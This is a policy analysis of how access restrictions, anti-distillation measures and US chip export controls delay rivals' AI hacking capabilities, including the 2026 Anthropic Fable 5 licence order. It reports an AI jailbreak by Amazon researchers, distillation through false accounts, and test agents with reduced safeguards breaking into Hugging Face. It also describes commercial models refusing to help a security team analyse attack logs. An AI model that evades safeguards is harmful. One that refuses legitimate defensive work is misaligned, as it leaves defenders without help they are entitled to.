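Suppose a company finishes a model that can find and exploit serious software flaws, and a rival government would need six months to build an equivalent on its own. Training on the model's answers would shorten that to four months. Using the model directly, without effective filters, would give the government the capability immediately.

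| What the company blocks | When the rival has the capability | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | At once | None |
| Direct use for hacking | After 4 months | 4 months |
| Direct use for hacking, and distillation | After 6 months | 6 months |

The middle row describes a company whose filters stop hacking requests but not the ordinary coding questions that a distiller asks through false accounts. Blocking distillation as well adds two months to the delay. Blocking direct use delays the rival until it has its own model, whether that takes four months or six. These delays assume that the blocks work. The Atlantic Council reports that Chinese companies have bought American AI services through subsidiaries in Singapore, and a state that found a similar way around the blocks would face a shorter delay.

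The value of the delay depends on how fast defenders repair their software. Suppose they use the model to find all the relevant flaws on the first day, and each flaw has the same chance of being fixed on any later day. After t months, with an average repair time of m months,

share of flaws fixed = 1 − e^(−t/m).

Landolt and colleagues assume that fixing a flaw in the software sector takes about 63 days on average, or roughly two months. At that speed, defenders have fixed 86 percent of the flaws after four months and 95 percent after six. Blocking distillation delays the rival's model from four months to six, so it cuts the share of flaws still open when the model arrives from 14 to 5 percent.

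| Average time to fix a flaw | Fixed after 2 months (%) | After 4 months (%) | After 6 months (%) | After 12 months (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 86 | 98 | over 99 | over 99 |
| 2 months | 63 | 86 | 95 | over 99 |
| 6 months | 28 | 49 | 63 | 86 |
| 12 months | 15 | 28 | 39 | 63 |

Blocking distillation delays the rival by two months, which helps least when defenders fix flaws very quickly. If repairs take one month on average, the delay raises the share of flaws fixed before the rival catches up by less than 2 percentage points, because defenders have fixed nearly everything by the fourth month. If repairs take six months on average, the delay raises that share by more than 14 points, but over a third of the flaws are still open when the rival catches up. A shorter lag hurts even fairly quick defenders. If the rival needed only two months to catch up and repairs took two months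 on average, 37 percent of the flaws would still be open.

In reality nobody knows when a rival will get its equivalent, and an average of six months includes some much earlier arrivals. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats both the repair and the rival's arrival as random. The chance that the repair comes first, and also comes before the company releases the model to everyone at time τ, is

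r ÷ (r + a) × (1 − e^(−(r + a)τ)),

where r is one divided by the average repair time and a is one divided by the average time until the rival has its equivalent. With averages of two and six months and no general release, the chance is 75 percent, well below the 95 percent for a rival certain to arrive at six months. If distillation shortens the rival's average to four months, the chance drops to 67 percent. If the rival's average stays at six months but the company releases the model without effective safeguards after three, it is 65 percent.

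Repairs may actually take longer than two months. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) cites delays of weeks to months across organisations. AI could also add to the backlog of unfixed flaws by finding them faster than engineers can fix them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models companies in that position and finds that faster discovery alone isn't enough to protect them.

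A patch can also help an attacker, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what was fixed and then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Landolt and colleagues report that this now takes hours instead of days or weeks. A state with good hackers can do it without the newest model, so some of the flaws counted as open in the example would be exposed even during the delay.

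Landolt and colleagues also calculate that a company should give defenders exclusive access to Mythos Preview for 168 days, or about five and a half months. In their model, this lowers the rate of attacks to 0.27 per week, from 0.34 with immediate public release. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the success rates for attackers and defenders came from GPT-5.1 playing five imaginary security experts. Their model also assumes that the attacker can't get an equivalent AI model within the 168 days. If a rival had one after four months, the last six weeks of exclusive access would gain nothing.

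### Whether restriction speeds up substitutes

Huang replies that restriction shortens the delay it is meant to create. In IBTimes UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says US Chip Restrictions Helped Chinese AI Companies*, he says export controls left a "vacuum" that Chinese companies filled. According to IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*, he repeated the warning in prepared remarks to Congress in December 2026 but also said that national security must set the limits on exports.

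Others with less at stake in chip sales also expect the effect of controls to fade. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites smuggling and more efficient algorithms, which let developers do more with the chips they have. CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute* estimates that chip restrictions provide "a handful of years of lead time" but won't stop China from eventually making advanced chips itself. After the US restricted Anthropic's models in June, Security Boulevard's *Trying to Control AI is Like Holding Sand* (2026) suggested that governments outside China would also look for substitutes, turning to several suppliers and to open-weight models.

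Chinese companies describe their position differently from Huang, and China evidently doesn't have all the chips it needs. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that Tencent's president said of the US limits on rented computing power in November, "It sets everyone back in China." Alibaba said it might scale back its plans for data centres, and DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. Beijing has also withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips and urged companies to buy Chinese ones. It would probably support its own chip industry whatever Washington did, so restriction does less to encourage Chinese substitutes than Huang suggests.

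Restriction could still slow China down now and make it self-sufficient sooner. An unnamed scholar who advises the Chinese government told The Straits Times that the curbs give China "a window period to grow ourselves". Whether restriction benefits the United States on balance depends on when the most important capabilities arrive. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that tight chip controls make more sense if decisive AI is close. If it is decades away, a few months gained now are worth less than China's continued dependence on American suppliers.

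### Possession and quantity

According to Commey, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3. A thousand installations of that size, for an army, a civil service and their researchers, would take 64,000 chips. If these were as fast as H100s, they would use most of the computing power of Huawei's site at Horinger. thezvi therefore calls it "actively suicidal" for America to respond to better Chinese models by selling China the chips to run them. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that distillation also eases China's chip shortage, because the teacher model's answers come from American data centres and leave Chinese chips free for other work.

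Quantity matters much less for targeted hacking. AISI estimates that a long attack attempt with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so a million dollars would pay for more than 20,000 attempts. CNAS expects better models to make intrusions by Chinese state hacking groups faster, harder to detect and easier to scale. It names Volt Typhoon, which gained footholds in American critical infrastructure, and Salt Typhoon, which broke into telephone companies. Those groups already have skilled people and chosen targets, so even a few copies of a capable model could help them considerably. A shortage of chips does more to limit attacks on thousands of targets at once, or use of the model throughout a government.

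### Poorer states and criminals

For the many governments that can't train a frontier model, premise 1 holds only if someone else publishes an equivalent or they steal one. Criminals and small groups are in the same position, but with less money and usually no intelligence service.

Commey's model shows how different the effect on these groups can be. It measures what releasing a model adds to a group's expected capability by a given date:

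added capability = usefulness of the model × chance that the group would not yet have a substitute.

If a state gets a substitute after six months on average, with the same random timing as before, it has an 86 percent chance of having one after a year. Releasing the model then would add, on average, only 14 percent of the model's usefulness to what the state already has. Restriction would by then have lost most of its effect on the state, but it would still have its full effect on a criminal gang with no other source.

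Safeguards also hinder criminal gangs more than states. A gang that rents a model through an API has to get past its filters, and even removable safeguards on published weights can put off casual users who don't know how to remove them. A state can avoid both. Restrictions may be futile against a state's hackers, but that is no reason to drop safeguards against everyone else.

### When someone publishes an equivalent

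When a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model equivalent to an American one, criminals get it at the same time as governments. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that nobody can detect misuse when people run a model on their own machines. AISI estimates that GLM-5.2 trails closed models at hacking by four to seven months, so that is also a rough estimate of how long American filters keep a given level of hacking ability from criminals.

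Delaying a developer that publishes its weights also delays everyone who would download them, which is a reason to restrict it, but that protection ends on the day of publication. Semafor considers a ban on open-weight models futile and recommends preparing for a world in which anyone can download a powerful model and use it without guardrails.

Hardware keeps some of these users out. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that people running models on their own equipment can usually manage only small ones. But a gang can rent chips instead. At the prices assumed earlier, 64 H100s cost $96 to $192 an hour, which a successful ransomware group could easily afford. The main protection left would be the chip owner's checks on its customers.

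The best Chinese models may not always be free to download. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) cites reports that Beijing is considering tighter controls on exporting its most advanced models. If Beijing imposed them, safeguards on American models would keep frontier capabilities from criminals for longer, but the Chinese government would still have an equivalent model.

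### When restriction delays the defenders

Premise 5 holds to some extent for almost any restriction. A ban on access by foreign nationals, for example, would lock out many of the engineers who build the models. Up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, according to Lawfare. Just Security argues that blanket bans on exporting models would harm American innovation while doing little to reduce foreign risks.

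The main security drawback of restricting models is that it can also hold back defenders. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a joint statement in which Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others said that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The signatories include companies that sell chips or publish open-weight models, and the leading closed-model developers did not initially sign.

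Commey describes a case that supports their point, in which the defender faced more safeguards than the attacker. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, commercial models refused to help because the records contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, running on its own machines.

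In Commey's model, restriction gives a state an advantage over defenders whenever the state finds substitutes faster than they do. If the state already has an equivalent, restriction no longer affects what it can do, so only preventing misuse by other people can justify defenders' loss of access. Hospitals and small companies are less able than a major state to train or steal a model, but they can download the same published weights.

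Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards came out best in 44 percent, giving defenders early access before publication in 31 percent, keeping the model under controlled access in 18 percent, and publishing it with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the assumptions. Controlled access came out best in 8 percent of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32 percent with wider ones. A government choosing a policy for a real model would need to know how quickly its rivals can find substitutes and how quickly its defenders can turn access into working patches. Commey lists both among the quantities nobody has yet measured.

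## What the evidence implies for controls on chips

How soon a rival can build a substitute for an American model depends partly on how many advanced chips it can get. The United States has limited China's supply since 2022 and tightened the limits in November 2026. If BIS, the agency that runs the controls, enforces the new limit, no Chinese company will be able to pretrain a frontier model on chips rented outside China and the United States without a BIS licence. The limit still leaves plenty of computing power for training an existing model on copied answers.

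### Controls since 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first broad controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A year later it extended them to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, and in December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for chips worldwide and for the weights of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce that rule. This left exporters unsure which older requirements still applied, until BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad still did, according to Crowell & Moring's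 *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse applications to sell high-performance AI chips to China. It now reviews applications for some of these chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case under strict conditions, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains. To qualify for this review, a chip must be under 21,000 TPP (total processing performance, the measure of chip speed in US rules) and under a cap on memory speed. An H200 has about 15,800 TPP, the same as an H100, while a B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, has 36,000.

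The US has approved the export of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). If most of these are H200s and all arrive, they will provide almost three quarters as much computing power as the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Chinese laboratories are thought to rent abroad for frontier training. But Beijing has held up a shipment of about 600,000 H200s, so the Chinese government is also restricting the supply.

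BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for Chinese companies' sites outside China. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting permission to install H200s in Shanghai than in Malaysia. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and ChinaTalk reports that BIS returned all the applications without action.

### The rule of November 2026

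Chinese companies could still rent the chips they weren't allowed to buy. Operators built data centres for them in neighbouring countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the US government's attempt to end these rentals.

BIS announced the rule on 15 November, filed it for public inspection on 16 November, and published it in the Federal Register on 19 November. It took effect on publication (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

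Under the rule's main provision, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS adds up the access at a single site or across sites that share resources and workloads.

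A data centre operator that already has the chips also needs a licence before it starts serving such companies above the threshold. One that was already serving them has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide each application individually and hasn't said what it will consider.

To show that it didn't know of a prohibited use, a chip supplier must collect the data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule also covers customers who train or provide models for companies from the embargoed countries, so those companies can't legally avoid it by hiring an intermediary.

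BIS now also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

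Finally, the rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS never enforced that rule, so the repeal changes little in practice, but it does remove the control on exporting model weights.

The new rule has two large gaps. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). ChinaTalk expects BIS to deal with the first gap. BIS also exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or videos for users.

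A court might also find that BIS lacks the authority for parts of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to tell companies that its regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity. BIS also supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it thought it needed a new law. Congress hasn't passed the bill. BIS now says that its 2023 rule already required a licence for some of these arrangements, such as a Chinese company using more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

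### What 12 million TPP can train

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H100, 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers give about 15,800 TPP. National Law Review uses the slightly more exact figure of 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

On that many chips, at the 40 percent utilisation assumed earlier, a run on the scale of Grok 4 would take

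5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (758 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40) ≈ 1.7 billion seconds, or 53 years.

Leading models may already need twice as much compute. David Sacks associated them with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP in remarks on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

The same 758 chips could train the student model from the earlier cost estimate on its teacher's answers in less than two days. The table also includes the student's other training and a larger set of answers, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, again at 5,000 tokens each.

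| Training | FLOP | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier run on the scale of Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |
| Student: reinforcement learning (at 10 percent utilisation) | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 years |
| Student: pretraining | 6 × 10²⁴ | 7.6 months |
| Student: training on 151 million answers | 2.3 × 10²³ | 9 days |
| Student: training on 28.8 million answers | 4.3 × 10²² | 40 hours |

The threshold therefore blocks pretraining far better than it blocks fine-tuning on copied outputs, but it doesn't block all pretraining. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3, which 758 chips of the same speed could supply in about five months. A company could still train a model on the scale of those from late 2024 without exceeding the limit.

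Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this. To make the 40-hour job take a year, BIS would have to set the limit at about 55,000 TPP, or three to four H100s. It would then have to check nearly every small business that rents a server abroad, and a government could still do the training on a few smuggled chips.

A company could also rent just under the limit at several unconnected data centres. This wouldn't help much with pretraining, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide, since copies of a model can generate answers separately. With ten sites, the student's reinforcement learning would take about three months instead of 2.5 years. BIS might treat the sites as linked if they worked on the same job, but it would first have to discover that they did.

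The threshold also allows enough chips to run a strong model. At 64 chips per copy of Kimi K3, 758 chips could run eleven copies. That is far too few for a popular commercial service but more than enough for a small hacking unit.

### Two readings of the same arithmetic

Chip controls can still slow governments that improve their models by copying answers from other models. Copied answers improve a strong base model much more than a weak one, and training a strong one takes a lot of computing power. Controls that delay a model like Kimi K3 therefore also delay every government that would build on it. But keeping larger clusters out of China does little to stop a government that already has a good open-weight model from improving it at one task, which can take two days on chips that need no licence.

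Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion, that controls limit copying because "executing this extraction at scale requires access to advanced chips". The table contradicts this for plain imitation. Anthropic's own data centres produce the answers, and training the student on them would take only nine days on 758 chips, even for the largest campaign Anthropic has reported. Ten times as many answers would take three months and still not require a licence.

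Anthropic's argument works better for another kind of copying. Anthropic says some distillers use Claude to write tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. The student model must attempt those tasks many times on its owner's chips, and this is the most chip-intensive part of its training. Copied tasks are therefore of little use to a laboratory without enough chips to run the attempts. The same applies when the teacher model grades the student's attempts, because the student has to generate each attempt first.

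Copied answers can therefore weaken the controls by replacing some of the computing power a laboratory needs, such as what it would spend on finding good solutions by trial and error. They also make the laboratory's remaining chips more productive, which increases what China gains from every extra chip and so what the United States gains by withholding it. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and the balance probably differs between a laboratory competing for the lead and a government that wants one hacking tool.

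Anthropic also warns against treating the rapid progress of Chinese models as proof that chip controls have failed, since copying may explain part of that progress. The warning is fair, but if copying did help Chinese laboratories catch up, the controls failed to protect some of the lead they were meant to preserve, even if they restricted chips exactly as designed.

### Rented chips

Rented chips are the part of China's supply that the new rule could reduce most. They matter more for frontier training than their share of that supply suggests, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips do. ChinaTalk's estimates of that share are rough. In April it estimated more than a third, but after building a new model of the supply it now estimates a fifth.

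Epoch AI tracks overseas sites with likely Chinese tenants, and about 94 percent of the computing power it counts there is at three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor. This makes the rule easier to enforce than its worldwide scope suggests, because inspectors could start with those three sites. However, the count would miss smaller or better hidden sites.

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how much later Chinese companies reach a given level of computing power than they would have without it. It estimates that each additional tenth of the rented supply that the rule stops adds a bit more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would require stopping roughly half of that supply. ChinaTalk cautions that a delay in computing power doesn't translate directly into a delay in capability, because laboratories can also catch up by copying or stealing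 models.

How much BIS stops will depend partly on the exemption for recommender systems. Chris McGuire, an expert quoted by ChinaTalk, said a broad reading of the exemption could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from one customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance runs recommender systems but also trains language models, and the same chips can do both. An inspector who sees only that the chips are in use can't tell which job they are doing.

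The rule, or at least the pressure that came before it, may already have discouraged some deals. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle had agreed to lease Tencent 100,000 chips for five years but called off the deal in early November after hearing concerns from US officials. If those chips were H100s, the deal would have been about 130 times the new limit.

### Smuggled chips and the Megaspeed case

Smuggling gets around the limits on chip sales and rentals, and the best-known current case involves both. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, an investigation published in October 2025 claimed that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion worth of them into China.

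At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $2 billion would buy about 67,000 H100-class chips. In a single cluster, they could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about seven months. Smugglers are more likely to sell to many buyers than to one, but a single diversion this large could undo much of what export controls achieve.

US investigators have been slow to establish what happened. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported that no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia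 were known as of 11 November 2026.

The "no sell" listing may not have stopped the chips either. Tom's Hardware cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments for eight months afterwards. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship to Megaspeed, and Megaspeed denies breaking any law. Until a court has examined the claims, the case is better evidence of weak supervision than of how many chips reached China.

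The United States has brought charges in other cases. According to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, the two departments said in their joint statement that they had charged 17 people in six investigations into smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. Prosecutions confirm that large-scale smuggling happens, but the number of charges doesn't show how much, because more charges could mean more smuggling or better policing. Epoch AI's wide range of estimates reflects this problem. Even its lowest estimate, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is more than the 200,000 chips assumed for a 73-day frontier run.

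Better enforcement could stop smugglers from bringing in enough chips to fill a data centre, but it could hardly keep a government from obtaining the few dozen it needs to run a stolen or downloaded model.

### Chips that Chinese companies design or make

BIS can't refuse a licence for a chip that China makes entirely by itself, so the United States tries to limit production, for example through controls on high-bandwidth memory. A fast processor spends much of its time idle if memory can't supply data quickly enough. BIS also tries to reduce demand. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could violate US export controls. The warning may discourage foreign buyers, but a Chinese government agency has little reason to obey it.

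The November rule closes another route, in which a Chinese company designs its own chip and pays a foreign factory to make it. BIS presumes that advanced chips made this way are for data centres and need a licence, and it has now removed some of the ways manufacturers could show otherwise. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. The phone makers will probably get their chips eventually. The number of data centre chips China obtained this way is unknown, and ChinaTalk leaves them out of its estimate of the rule's effect.

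Companies that lose access to foreign factories will need more chips from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, which already can't meet demand. Huawei's site at Horinger would take about six months to do a training run the size of Grok 4's, so Chinese chips are good enough for large training runs if someone gathers enough of them in one place. Output will probably grow as factories expand. Chip controls can therefore have the most effect in the next few years, and they would lose much of it if Huawei made enough chips for China's laboratories.

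### How Chinese companies respond to the shortage

Executives at Tencent and Moonshot have described computing power as a constraint, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it had too little. Such statements by Chinese developers are imperfect evidence of a shortage, because a developer may blame a lack of chips for a disappointing model or exaggerate the shortage to persuade Beijing to allow more imports.

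The companies' attempts to buy chips are more convincing evidence. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s, which would cost about $34 billion at $30,000 each. They could hardly justify spending that much if copied answers had removed their need for advanced chips, although much of the order may have been for running models rather than training them. Anthropic also accuses Alibaba of the largest copying campaign on record. If the accusation is right, Alibaba sought hundreds of thousands of American chips in the same year that it copied Claude's answers.

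Some of the finished models also appear to have been trained on advanced chips. According to ChinaTalk, Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that four Chinese laboratories had trained six leading models on Blackwell chips. Since the laboratories can't legally buy Blackwells, they must have rented or smuggled them. MeriTalk reports that Senator Maria Cantwell cited press accounts of Alibaba and ByteDance training models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The laboratories accused of copying evidently still depend on such chips for their best models.

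### What to control, and how strictly

The large clusters deserve most of BIS's attention. Frontier pretraining needs them, outsiders can often detect them by their power use and construction, and a company that loses one can't easily replace it with hundreds of small rentals. Checking whether DayOne's largest customer uses its chips for recommendations would do more to slow Chinese pretraining than lowering the 12 million TPP threshold.

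Controls on different routes to computing power also need to be coordinated. A Chinese company that loses access to chips in Johor could rent them in Virginia until BIS closes that gap, or seek to buy H200s for use in China. If BIS approves H200 sales on the scale of the 879,000 chips already reported, and Beijing allows the imports, China could regain much of the training capacity it would lose under the remote-access rule. The sales might still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as keeping Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia.

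Enforcement is uncertain for political reasons too. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. ChinaTalk reports accusations that Howard Lutnick, whose department must enforce the rule, had stalled action against chip diversion. The departments' joint statement, however, praises his work on Megaspeed. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), which could also make Washington hesitate to enforce it. The first real sign will be how BIS treats existing data centres after the February 2027 deadline.

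Once a suitable open-weight model exists, even strictly enforced chip controls would make little difference to a government that wants one hacking model. The controls can delay the open-weight model's release and limit how many copies the government runs, but they can't prevent a few weeks of training on a small cluster. Keeping a dangerous skill out of that training therefore depends on who can get useful answers from the frontier model.

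## What the evidence implies for rules on who may use a model

In June 2026 the US government required a licence for foreign nationals to use two of Anthropic's models, then dropped the requirement after 18 days. Since then, the government and the AI companies have relied mainly on staged access, in which vetted customers get a model's most dangerous functions and everyone else gets a filtered version. The companies also turn away customers based on their country or ownership, but Chinese companies have found ways around those rules.

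### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. In a letter on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

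Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. Its other models stayed available.

The government has never published its evidence. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reports that the underlying worry was misuse by military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein presents both this account and Anthropic's very different one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws,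 and that it found only minor flaws that were already known.

Anthropic later tested this. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, and outsiders would need Amazon's report to repeat the tests. But Anthropic named the models, so the government could easily have contradicted its claims.

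Anthropic also objected to the standard of recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying this standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". FAR.AI's later tests support this argument, since attackers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not those of Fable 5. The government could reply that a jailbreak matters more on a model that is better at hacking.

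On 26 June Lutnick exempted more than 100 US institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

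### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to chip makers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that nobody had used one this broadly before.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, found no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

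It is also unclear what Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

- **The weights.** These are the technology itself, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people needed to fix a jailbreak, and no ordinary users.
- **The answers.** Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include instructions for a cyberattack. But Lutnick's letter named the models and didn't mention particular answers, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes.
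- **Access to the running model.** BIS published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The bill that would give BIS power over remote access passed the House in January 2026 but hasn't become law.

The government could argue that access amounts to a transfer because users can distil the model. Harvard Law Review counters that programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States covers only the source code. The distillation experiments also weaken the government's argument, because a distiller gets answers that can improve a model it already has, and it needs at least thousands of them. Yet the order treated a lawyer in Toronto who asked one question the same way as a laboratory that sent 151 million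 requests.

A court may never settle the matter, because the government lifted the controls a week after Legion LegalTech, a Californian company, sued on 23 June. But BIS has not given up the power it claimed. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that companies now know it has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026). He also said no other department had to approve the letter.

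Some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court after refusing to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. But two weeks after its order to Anthropic, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This makes it less likely that hostility to Anthropic fully explains the order, although OpenAI received only a request.

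### What the shutdown cost and what it stopped

The shutdown mostly hurt people the government had no reason to fear. Some of Legion's developers are Canadians working from Canada, and they lost access to the models their product depends on. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington.

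The shutdown's benefits are harder to find. Nobody has shown publicly that it prevented an attack. It probably did little against copying, because Anthropic's older models stayed online and most of the copying Anthropic has described used them. Alibaba's campaign continued into July, although Anthropic's totals can't show whether traffic dipped while Fable 5 was off. Moonshot still launched Kimi K3 two weeks after the shutdown ended, probably because K3 had learned more from Opus than from Fable 5.

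### Access by vetted customer

Ten days before the order, President Trump signed an executive order that takes a gentler approach. Developers can voluntarily show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted some version of this, offering several levels of access to one underlying model.

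| Version | Who gets it | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | The general public | Writing exploits, most searches for software flaws, risky biology and chemistry |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Partners in Project Glasswing and other approved organisations | Openly malicious requests, but much less defensive cyber work |
| GPT-6 Astra, general version | ChatGPT subscribers and developers who use the API | Advanced cyber work, such as creating exploits |
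| GPT-6 Astra, full cyber access | A small group of testers, including the US government | Little or nothing in cybersecurity |

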